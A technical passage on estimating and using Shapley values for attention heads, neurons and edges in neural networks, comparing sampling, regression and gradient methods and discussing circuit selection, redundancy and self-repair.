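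For GPT-2 small, 400 orders take 58,000 runs on a single prompt, so 100 prompts would take 5.8 million. Drawing a new prompt for each order takes fewer runs. By additivity, the average of a head's contributions still estimates its mean value over prompts, and their spread now reflects variation between prompts as well as between orders. Ghorbani and Zou did something similar in *Neuron Shapley*, evaluating each order on a fresh batch of 128 images.

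Different orders can pass through the same coalition, so *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing each coalition's payoff to avoid repeating runs. This helps a lot with a few players but little with 144, because the orders then rarely share a coalition except near the beginning and the end. On a single prompt, it would save only about 2% of the runs in 400 orders.

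A better way to reduce the error is to follow each order with its reverse. In the four-head game, A joins before B in one of the two orders, so A's average over the pair is exactly 2. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one such pair gives the exact values of all players whenever interactions involve at most two players. When larger groups interact, the benefit can be small. Suppose again that eight heads are interchangeable, so the first to join adds 4 and the others add nothing. Averaging an order and its reverse gives 2 to each of the heads that come first and last among the eight and 0 to the other six, although all eight have a value of 0.5. The variance is only 14% lower than with two unrelated orders.

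### Intervals and rankings

With enough orders, the errors follow a normal distribution, so an interval of about two standard errors either side of the estimate should contain the true value 95% of the time. For A, after 400 orders, that is ±0.2. In practice, the standard deviation has to be estimated from the sample, and this estimate can be misleading when contributions are large but rare. With the eight interchangeable heads and only 20 orders, a given head has a 7% chance of never joining first, in which case its estimate would be 0 and its interval would have zero width.

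*Neuron Shapley* uses a more cautious interval, the empirical Bernstein bound, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. For A, it gives about ±0.36 after 400 orders. Computing the bound requires the difference between the largest and smallest possible contributions. That is easy to find for accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, but a logit difference has no fixed limits.

An interval should also cover the variation that matters for the claim. If a researcher samples thousands of orders on the same ten prompts, the error can be tiny for those prompts but large for the task in general. Anyone reporting Shapley values for heads should therefore give the number of prompts and the number of orders, and say whether the interval covers variation across orders, prompts or both.

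Many readers care more about the ranking than about the values. In the four-head game, A should rank above C, but after 16 sampled orders A's estimate falls below C's about one time in ten. A and B have equal values, so no amount of sampling will establish which ranks higher.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides two tests for such cases. One starts with the highest score and tests whether it really exceeds all the others, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first score that fails. The result is the number of top places whose order is reliable. The other test fixes a number $K$ in advance and checks whether the top $K$ players are the right ones, in any order, by comparing each of them with every player outside the group.

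Both tests assume that the players' estimates are independent, which is true if a researcher samples separately for each player. Using the same orders for several heads violates this assumption. Whenever A contributes 4, B contributes 0, so their errors are opposite. After 400 orders, the standard error of the gap between them is 0.2, but assuming independence gives 0.14. Goldwasser and Hooker found their tests somewhat conservative in practice, even for methods with mildly correlated estimates. For redundant heads, it would be safer to compute the standard error from the difference between the two heads' contributions in each order.

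They also warn against sampling until a ranking becomes significant and then stopping. Each new look at the data is another chance for a false positive, which raises the error rate above the test's stated level. Their algorithms avoid this by using a sequential test designed for repeated looks or by calculating the necessary sample size.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, obtains all the values from one regression. It looks for numbers $\phi_i$ such that the payoff of each coalition is as close as possible to the sum of its members' numbers. With $v(\emptyset) = 0$, it minimizes

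$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Big( v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2$$

subject to the condition that all the $\phi_i$ sum to $v(N)$. With these weights, and with every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 144 heads, the 288 coalitions that have one head present or one head absent carry 18% of the total weight.

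In practice, researchers fit the regression to a sample of coalitions. Each run helps to estimate every head's value, whereas a run in an order affects the contributions of only two heads. The sample needs at least 143 suitably different coalitions to determine the values of 144 heads, so the minimum number of runs is about the same as for one order.

Sampled KernelSHAP can give different results each time it runs. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran it 20 times on the same input, with 200 coalitions per run. Only 74% of the features that appeared in any explanation appeared in all of them. They attribute this to how KernelSHAP chooses which coalitions to evaluate. With 15 features and 1,200 coalitions, it includes all 30 coalitions with one feature present or one absent and all 210 with two present or two absent. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from the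 other sizes.

Kelodjou and colleagues instead evaluate all coalitions of one size before moving on to the next. If the budget leaves no size partly evaluated, every run gives the same values. Those values can still be inaccurate, and repeating the calculation won't reveal the error because every run uses the same coalitions.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) still samples coalitions at random but never draws the same one twice. The error falls to zero once the sample includes every coalition, and the variance estimates can account for this. The gain should be largest for small games, since a sample from a game with 144 heads covers almost none of the coalitions.

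Mayer and Wüthrich compared KernelSHAP with sampling orders in a game with ten players. They paired each coalition with its complement and each order with its reverse. For the same number of samples, sampling orders gave clearly smaller errors. But a pair of orders takes about ten times as many runs as a pair of coalitions, and after adjusting for this, KernelSHAP had smaller errors.

Sampling orders has another advantage when the players form groups that don't interact. Each order then gives the correct total for every group, so only the division within groups is uncertain. In the four-head game, A and B receive 4 between them in every order. KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee correct group totals. In a five-player example, it gave a player −0.859 after 100 samples, while one pair of orders gave the exact value, −0.815. The same pair was far off for the three players with more complicated interactions,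 giving one of them 1.48 instead of 0.60.

### Truncation and the bandit algorithm

Sampling whole orders becomes impractical with thousands of players. *Neuron Shapley* covers two image classifiers, Inception-v3 with 17,216 filters and SqueezeNet with 2,976. Filters are an image network's counterpart to neurons. Ghorbani and Zou mainly wanted to identify the 100 most important filters, and they saved time in two ways.

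First, they removed filters from the intact network in random order, stopped when performance fell below a threshold, and counted all remaining contributions as 0. Removing a random 10% of the filters was enough to break Inception-v3, so they could skip more than 90% of the runs in each order.

Truncation suits accuracy, which can't fall much further once it reaches chance level. It is riskier for logit differences, which may still change when most heads are missing. It can also remove the credit of redundant heads. In any removal order, only the last of eight interchangeable heads to be removed gets credit, so if the payoff falls below the threshold before that removal, none of the eight gets any.

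The second saving comes from treating the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves deciding which options to keep sampling. The algorithm keeps an interval for each filter's value and, after each sampled order, compares it with the current 100th-largest estimate. If the whole interval lies above or below that estimate, the algorithm classes the filter as inside or outside the top 100 and stops sampling it. The algorithm continues until it has classified every filter, within a small tolerance.

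On SqueezeNet, the bandit algorithm needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and truncation reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. The values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. For Inception-v3, the full procedure still took 45 million passes through the network, or 21 hours on 100 machines.

The algorithm checks its intervals after every order, so Goldwasser and Hooker's warning applies here too. The intervals were wider than necessary on SqueezeNet, which may offset the problem. The algorithm is also less useful for someone who needs accurate values for all players, because it leaves most values imprecise by design.

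### The multilinear extension

Gradients offer a much cheaper route because one backward pass through a network gives the derivative of the payoff with respect to every head. To relate these derivatives to the Shapley value, suppose each head $i$ is intact with probability $t_i$, independently of the others. The expected payoff is

$$f(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} v(S) \prod_{i \in S} t_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - t_i)$$

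This function is the multilinear extension of the game. It equals $v(S)$ when every probability is 0 or 1. Because it is linear in each $t_i$ separately, its derivative with respect to $t_i$ is the expected payoff with head $i$ intact minus the expected payoff with it ablated. This difference is the head's expected marginal contribution to a random coalition.

Now let all the probabilities have the same value $t$ and increase it from 0 to 1. This traces the diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities. A particular coalition $S$ of the other heads occurs with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}$, and integrating over $t$ gives

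$$\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-|S|-1}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

This is exactly the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula, so

$$\phi_i(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial t_i}(t, \dots, t)\,dt$$

For the four-head game, $f = 4(t_A + t_B - t_A t_B) + 1.5\,t_C$. The derivative for A is $4(1 - t_B)$, which is $4(1-t)$ on the diagonal. Its integral from 0 to 1 is 2, A's Shapley value. Other measures of A's importance evaluate the same derivative at a single point. It is 4 at $t = 0$, which is A's effect alone, and 0 at $t = 1$, which is the leave-one-out effect. At $t = 1/2$ every coalition is equally likely, so the derivative is the Banzhaf value, which is also 2.

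The difficulty is that $f$ is an average over all coalitions, so a network can't compute it in one pass.

### Aumann–Shapley values and integrated gradients

A network can run with its heads partly ablated. If head $i$ would output $h_i$ and its reference value is $r_i$, an experimenter can replace the output with $r_i + t_i(h_i - r_i)$, where $t_i = 0$ ablates the head fully and $t_i = 1$ leaves it intact. Let $F(t)$ be the resulting payoff. $F$ equals $f$ when every $t_i$ is 0 or 1, but the two can differ in between. When every $t_i$ is $1/2$, $F$ is the payoff of a single network in which each head's output is halfway between $r_i$ and $h_i$, while $f$ is the average payoff of networks that each lack a random half of their heads.

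Integrating the derivative of $F$ along the diagonal gives the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to players who can participate partially. Integrated Gradients applies the same calculation to input features. With 20 points along the path, 20 forward and 20 backward passes cover all the heads, fewer than the 145 runs needed for a single joining order.

The two values agree if $F$ is linear in each $t_i$ separately, because $F$ and $f$ are then the same function. Otherwise they can differ even with two players. Suppose the payoff is $ab^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when present and 0 when absent. The payoff is 1 with both and 0 with only one, so the Shapley value of each is 1/2. Integrated Gradients uses the derivatives $b^2$ and $2ab$:

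$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, connect the two answers with a grid. Like Sundararajan and Najmi, they divide each player's change into $m$ equal steps and treat the steps as players. The total credit for a player's steps is its ordinary Shapley value when $m = 1$ and approaches its Aumann–Shapley value as $m$ grows. For $ab^2$, player $a$ receives $1/3 + 1/(6m)$, which is 1/2 with one step, 5/12 with two and 0.35 with ten.

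Belahcen and Mussard apply the grid to each interaction dividend separately and give an exact formula that groups together coalitions with the same number of steps from each player. For three players with ten steps each, the formula has about 4,000 terms instead of a billion coalitions. The number of terms still grows exponentially with the number of players, and they recommend the formula for up to about six players. For an image with 109 changed pixels, they sampled orders instead.

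They call the Shapley value's equal split biased because they take the integral as the correct answer. That is reasonable if the intermediate values are meaningful. In one of their examples, a patient's cholesterol rises from 240 to 258 while two other features also change. The equal split credits cholesterol with 0.0034 of the increase in predicted disease risk that comes from the interaction of the three, while the grid gives it −0.0044. A cholesterol level of 250 is possible, so the path between the two sets of feature values is relevant. A half-ablated attention head is harder to interpret. If the question is what happens when heads are present or absent, only the payoffs at the corners matter, and the equal split for $ab^2$ is correct.

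In practice, the difference between the grid and the equal split may often be small. On German credit data, the two methods ranked the changed features differently for 17 of 138 applicants. When Belahcen and Mussard turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing the highest-ranked pixels first, the classifier favoured 7 after four changes with the grid and after five with the equal split.

### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

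Attribution patching uses even less compute, since it takes the gradient at only one point. To estimate the effect of patching a head in the clean run, it multiplies the gradient with respect to the head's output by the difference between the head's corrupted and clean outputs. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect for every head. The method estimates leave-one-out effects, because all the other heads stay intact.

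Attribution patching, like patching, gives almost no credit to a redundant head. EAP-IG reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. At these points, two redundant heads are both partly missing, so a small change in either can affect the output.

Despite its name, EAP-IG doesn't generally give Aumann–Shapley values for a game over components. It multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between a component's saved outputs in the two runs. Suppose head E copies a signal from the prompt and head L copies E's output to the logits, which adds 1 to the payoff. The gradient and the output difference are both 1 for each head, so each gets a credit of 1. In the game with dimmer switches, the payoff is $t_E t_L$, and each head gets 1/2. EAP-IG scores edges rather than heads, but it also counts the same contribution repeatedly along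 a chain of edges.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, distinguish EAP-IG, which moves everything at once, from a version of integrated gradients that moves one head at a time. The second version can be made as accurate as desired, but it approaches the effect of patching that head alone, not its Shapley value. The payoff $ab^2$ shows how much the choice of method matters. (The second-order correction is explained below.)

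| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attribution patching with second-order correction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, one player at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, both players together | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

### The error of first-order estimates

Attribution patching overestimates $b$ because it extends a curve as a straight line. At $b = 1$ the slope of $b^2$ is 2, but removing $b$ lowers the payoff by only 1. Zhang and Wang divide this kind of error into two parts. If $M$ is the payoff as a function of one component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to it, then

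$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. The middle term requires only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass can compute. For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

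The estimates were compared with the results of actually patching each component. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
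| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On IOI, the five-step correction removed most of the error in two of these three models, but on Pythia a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The correction helped little with factual recall. The paper's text gives error reductions of 72–90% for attention heads after one correction, far larger than most of the results in its tables.

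Most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the patched component. Zhang and Wang tried correcting the estimate using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the error exceeded 750%. In GPT-2, patching ranked head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, as the seventh most important. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

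The amount of computation is a more serious problem. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting each head takes two backward passes per prompt, while patching it takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Correcting only the components that look unreliable avoids most of this computation, but patching those components instead seems simpler.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses exact patches to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes their median error and adds it to all the remaining estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts, so corrections learned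 on earlier factual prompts reduced the error in average effects on new ones by 75–79%.

Both papers use the effect of patching one component at a time as the ground truth. The second-order correction therefore includes a component's interaction with itself, as in $b^2$, but not its interactions with other components. Even a perfect correction would give a redundant head like A an effect of 0 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate effects for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

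### Choosing an estimator

Evaluating every coalition is best when there are up to about 15 players. This takes at most 32,768 runs per prompt, has no sampling error, and also gives the interaction dividends.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, sampling orders is a good default. A few hundred orders, each paired with its reverse and evaluated on a new prompt, take tens of thousands of short runs. The standard errors are easy to calculate, and the estimates always sum to the right total. KernelSHAP may be more accurate if the budget is only a few hundred to a few thousand runs, but it is worth repeating to see whether the ranking changes.

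With thousands of neurons, the bandit algorithm makes sense if you only need to find the top group and the payoff has known limits. You can add truncation if the payoff stops changing once enough neurons are missing, which you can check by running a few complete orders.

GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 edges, so one order takes about 32,000 runs per prompt, and gradients are the only practical way to score every edge. A researcher can use gradients to make a shortlist and then sample orders of the edges on it. Gradients from several points along a path are safer for this than gradients from the intact model alone, which could leave every redundant edge off the shortlist. The shortlist also defines a new game, whose payoffs depend on whether the edges left off it stay intact or are ablated. The resulting credits are therefore not estimates of the Shapley values in the game with all 32,000 edges.

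## Selecting components from the values

Researchers usually rank a model's components by Shapley value, then remove or keep those at one end of the ranking. In the four-head game, keeping the top two heads gives a poor circuit. A and B have the highest values but together produce a logit difference of 4, while A and C produce 5.5. Published experiments still report good results from such rankings, partly because many of them tested something other than finding a small circuit.

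### Removing the highest-ranked components

The best-known experiment, in *Neuron Shapley* (2020), ranked the filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to accuracy on ImageNet photographs. It removed a filter by replacing its output with its mean output. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing the top 30, or 0.2% of all the filters, reduced accuracy to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

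Ghorbani and Zou compared this ranking with one from neuron conductance, a gradient method that extends Integrated Gradients to neurons. When they removed filters in the order conductance ranked them, they had to remove about twice as many to do the same damage. They also compared the two methods on narrower tasks.

| Test | Before removal | After removal, conductance | After removal, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
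| Accuracy on carousels, top 10 filters removed (lower is better) | not given | 64% | 20% |
| Accuracy on carousels, top 20 filters removed (lower is better) | not given | 40% | 8% |
| Gender recognition on a balanced set of faces, harmful filters removed (higher is better) | 84.9% | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet accuracy, filters that an attack exploits removed (higher is better) | 74% | 53.2% | 67% |

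The third row is for SqueezeNet, which did badly on the faces of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on that group from 54.7% to 81.9%. In the fourth row, the attack makes tiny changes to an image to make the network misclassify it. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, although an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack.

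Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by leave-one-out effect, weight size and response size for four kinds of object, including zebras and dumbbells. Removing filters in order of Shapley value did the most damage overall. They plot the results as curves but don't state the margins.

A ranking does well on these tests mostly by finding the filters whose joint removal does the most harm, and the Shapley value is well suited to that. In the four-head game, the most harmful pair to remove is A and B, which lowers performance by 4, and the Shapley ranking puts those two at the top. The leave-one-out ranking puts C first, and removing C with any one other head lowers performance by only 1.5. But someone looking for a circuit wants a small set that produces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and giving A and B a full place each makes that set worse.

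Two later studies also removed top-ranked components, but neither compared the Shapley value with a simpler ranking. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, used BERT and RoBERTa, two older models with 144 attention heads each. They trained a classifier on top of each model to pick the grammatical sentence out of two. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, the payoff was the classifier's accuracy on 100 sentence pairs from BLiMP, so each construction had its own list of 144 Shapley values, one per head. They then grouped constructions with similar lists.

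If the groups are real, removing the top ten heads for one construction should hurt other constructions in its group more than those outside it. The difference was significant for three of six groups in BERT, but for only two of 125 random groups. The values therefore contain some information about which heads matter for which kind of grammar. Fekete and Bjerva caution that they ablated heads to zero, which can cause damage beyond the loss of what the heads contribute.

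*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. Each expert is a separate MLP, and the model uses two of the eight for each token. Estimating values for the 256 experts from 1,000 joining orders took just under nine days on one GPU. The payoffs were scores on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The arithmetic values also indicated which experts mattered on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced this to zero, and removing one high-ranked expert did about as much harm as removing the 70 lowest-ranked.

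The same work suggests that the computationally heavy ranking may not always be necessary. In small digit-recognition networks trained with a penalty on large weights, the neurons' Shapley values correlated strongly with the average size of their weights, which is trivial to compute. Without the penalty, there was almost no correlation in networks just large enough for the task.

### Removing the lowest-ranked components

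Removing the lowest-ranked components is closer to finding a circuit, because the result is judged by how well the remaining components work. Held and Yang (2022) did this in *Shapley Head Pruning* with XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They trained it on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in 15 languages. For each language, the payoff was accuracy on 512 examples, with absent heads set to zero. They then removed the four to nine heads per language whose confidence intervals lay entirely below zero. Their average results are as follows.

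| Heads removed | Mean accuracy over 15 languages |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Random | 70.1% |
| Lowest by size of gradient | 74.1% |
| Negative Shapley values | 75.2% |

The Shapley ranking beat the gradient ranking by 1.1 percentage points, but the gradient ranking uses only the size of each gradient, so it doesn't distinguish harmful heads from useful ones. Leave-one-out effects have a sign, and measuring them takes only 145 evaluations. Held and Yang didn't include them, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging over coalitions caused the improvement.

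On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%. Accuracy also improved in five of the other twelve languages, and the remaining seven had no heads to remove.

Held and Yang then removed heads one after another on the first task, from the lowest-ranked to the highest. Averaged over all model sizes, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the Shapley ranking than with the gradient ranking. The gap was widest, at 12.2 points, with 44% of the model left. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, the gradient ranking was better, though neither did much better than chance. The Shapley ranking took about 100 times as much computation.

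The ranking that beat the gradients in this comparison was not quite a Shapley ranking, which complicates the case for the Shapley value. Held and Yang's method uses a version of the bandit algorithm from *Neuron Shapley* and stops following an order once half of the heads are gone. When they estimated the values by plain sampling of orders instead, accuracy was 1.6 points lower on average, below that of the gradient ranking. The plain estimates may have been noisier, but stopping halfway also changes the quantity being estimated. For a redundant pair like A and B in a large network, averaging only the observed contributions gives each head 1 instead of 2, because the other is usually still intact when one is removed.

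Giving more weight to nearly intact models makes sense when the aim is to remove a few heads. Suppose head X lowers the payoff by 3 on its own but raises it by 1 when head Y is intact. Its Shapley value is −1, but removing it from the intact model lowers the payoff by 1.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, tried to save computation by keeping only the interaction dividends of single heads and pairs:

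$$\phi_i \approx d(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \neq i} d(\{i,j\})$$

This approximation is exact for the four-head game but can be badly wrong for larger redundant groups. In the earlier game with eight interchangeable heads, each head's own dividend is 4 and each pair's is −4. The approximation gives every head 4 − 14 = −10, but the Shapley value is 0.5.

Bouchaffra's experiment provides little evidence on this problem because its payoff measures how varied a group of heads' attention is, not how well the model performs. The payoff is the entropy, over 500 examples, of the positions that the heads attend to most. The pair dividends also have the wrong sign. Under the paper's general formula, the information that two heads share should be subtracted, but the score adds it, so a head that duplicates others moves up the ranking. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair scored 6.215, the natural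 logarithm of 500 and the highest value that 500 examples allow.

Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0, but for cuts of up to about 12%, random removal sometimes gave lower perplexity than removal by score. Bouchaffra did not compare the score with any other ranking.

### Why a ranking doesn't give the best set

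The payoff of a set $S$ is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it. The Shapley values of its members also include shares of dividends from groups that are only partly in $S$. Subtracting those shares gives

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \;-\; \sum_{T \not\subseteq S} \frac{|T \cap S|}{|T|}\, d(T)$$

The Shapley values of A and C add up to 3.5. This sum includes A's share of the dividend for the pair AB, which is −2, even though B is not in the set. Subtracting that share gives 5.5, the set's true payoff. The Shapley values of A and B add up to their true payoff of 4, because neither shares a dividend with a component outside the set.

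The Shapley value splits the −4 equally between the two heads, but the −4 doesn't apply when only one of them is in the circuit. The head that stays contributes 4, and adding the other would contribute nothing more. Heads that need each other cause the opposite error. If two heads produce 4 together and nothing alone, each has a value of 2, but a circuit with only one of them gets none of the 4.

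Redundancy can also keep a whole group out of the circuit. In the example of the name mover with eight backups, suppose that any one of the nine heads adds 4 to the payoff and the rest then add nothing more. Each has a value of about 0.44. If ten other heads add 0.5 each, they rank first, and a circuit of the ten highest-ranked heads has a payoff of 5. Replacing one of them with any of the nine would raise the payoff to 8.5.

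*Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses small invented games to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the aims of selecting input features. The four-head game shows how symmetry can do this. The best single head is A or B, and the best pair is C with either A or B. A ranking that puts the best head first and the best pair in the top two places must therefore put C between A and B. But any rule that satisfies symmetry, including the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out effect, gives A and B the same score, so C cannot come between them.

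Selecting heads by Shapley value is still reasonable in some cases. If no head ever lowers the payoff, a head with a Shapley value of 0 adds nothing to any coalition, so removing all such heads loses nothing. Logit differences don't meet this condition, because some heads lower them, but accuracy on an easy task may come close. The ranking is also reliable when interactions are small compared with the gaps between the values, since the correction in the formula above is then too small to change the order. Equal credit for A and B is useful to someone who wants to disable a behaviour or to list every head capable of producing it.

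Despite these replies, the components with the highest Shapley values do not form a good circuit when redundancy is common, as it seems to be in language models.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for the loss of an earlier one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. They are usually described as staying idle until the name movers fail and then taking over.

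*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes this, arguing that the later components already push against the answer in the intact model. Ablating the earlier component weakens the signal they respond to, so they push less, and the result looks like a repair.

Their main experiment used four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it:

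1. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one fact. They recorded the core neuron's activation on both.
2. They set the neuron to a chosen point on the line between the two activations. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves it unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ puts it at the midpoint, and $\lambda = -1$ gives it the partner's activation.
3. At each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict.

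The contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the verdict as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. The slopes also tended to be larger for components whose input weights line up with the core neuron's output, so some of the coupling can be seen in the weights without ablation.

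A component that switches on only after a failure should show a flat stretch and then a rise. Ahmad and colleagues take the straight line as evidence that the component doesn't work this way. The evidence is good but not decisive, because each point averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average could also look straight.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. The main results come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They report that earlier work by Rushing and Nanda found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

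The dispute matters for credit because an idle backup and a counterweight define different games. In an invented example, a name mover adds 4 by itself. The counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, and ablation sets the dose to 0.

| Heads intact | Payoff with an idle backup | Payoff with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Name mover only | 4 | 4 |
| Other head only | 4 | 1 |
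| Both | 4 | 3 |
| Shapley value of the name mover | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value of the other head | 2 | 0 |

The pair's dividend is negative in both games, which indicates redundancy in each. But the idle backup gets half of the credit, while the counterweight gets none, even though adding it always changes the payoff. Whether the counterweight belongs in the circuit depends on the aim. The name mover alone gives the highest payoff, 4, but only the two heads together reproduce the full model's payoff of 3.

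The choice of ablation also changes these numbers. If the experimenter patches the name mover from the opposite prompt, the dose is −1. The counterweight then contributes 3 when the name mover is absent, and its Shapley value rises from 0 to 1. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero and mean ablation also give doses that vary between prompts and that nobody chooses. They cite Vaidyanathan and others, who found that the measured effect of a patch contains interaction terms. On IOI, these terms grow in proportion to how far the patch moves the activation, and their sign depends on the head's role.

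### Interaction indices

Because single values hide redundancy, one remedy is to score pairs too. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* recommends this for its own method, since individual contributions can't show that two neurons do the same job. The simplest measure for heads $i$ and $j$ asks how much $j$'s marginal contribution changes when $i$ is present:

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

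The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced in 1999, averages this quantity over coalitions $S$ of the other heads, with weights like those of the Shapley value. The index is −4 for A and B, and 0 for every other pair in the four-head game. A researcher who sees −4 alongside Shapley values of 2 for both A and B knows that one of the two heads is enough.

Interaction indices of this kind don't add up to the model's payoff, so they are hard to use for predicting what a given set will do. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar designed Faith-Shap for that purpose. It extends the regression behind KernelSHAP by giving a number to each pair as well as to each player:

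$$v(S) \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} a_{ij}$$

The fit uses KernelSHAP's weights and must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. Larger groups can also have numbers, but this takes more computation. With no groups larger than pairs, Faith-Shap reproduces the four-head game exactly: 4 for A, 4 for B, 1.5 for C and −4 for the pair AB. A and C together therefore produce 4 + 1.5 = 5.5.

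Each of the eight interchangeable heads gets 1.67, and each pair gets −0.33. The true payoff is 4 no matter how many of the heads are present.

| Heads present | Sum of Shapley values | Faith-Shap with pairs | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.67 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adding values for pairs makes the predictions for small sets much more accurate, but we still can't tell from them that one head is enough. Faith-Shap is much more accurate here than the pairwise approximation of the Shapley value because it fits the pair values to all the payoffs, whereas the approximation computes exact dividends and drops those of larger groups.

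The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, so the regression needs more than ten thousand coalitions even before allowing for noise. Restricting the pairs to a few dozen promising heads would be sensible. Choosing a circuit from the result is a separate optimisation problem, but it does not require running the model again.

### Re-estimating after each choice

Another remedy is to choose components a few at a time and recompute the values after each choice. Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, tested this on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The players were the neurons in its fully connected part, and the payoff was accuracy. They compared three procedures at the network size that they judged to be critical, about 22% of the neurons:

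| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Estimate the values once and keep the highest | 58.5% |
| Remove the lowest few, re-estimate, repeat | 87.1% |
| Start from nothing, add the highest few, re-estimate, repeat | 91.6% |

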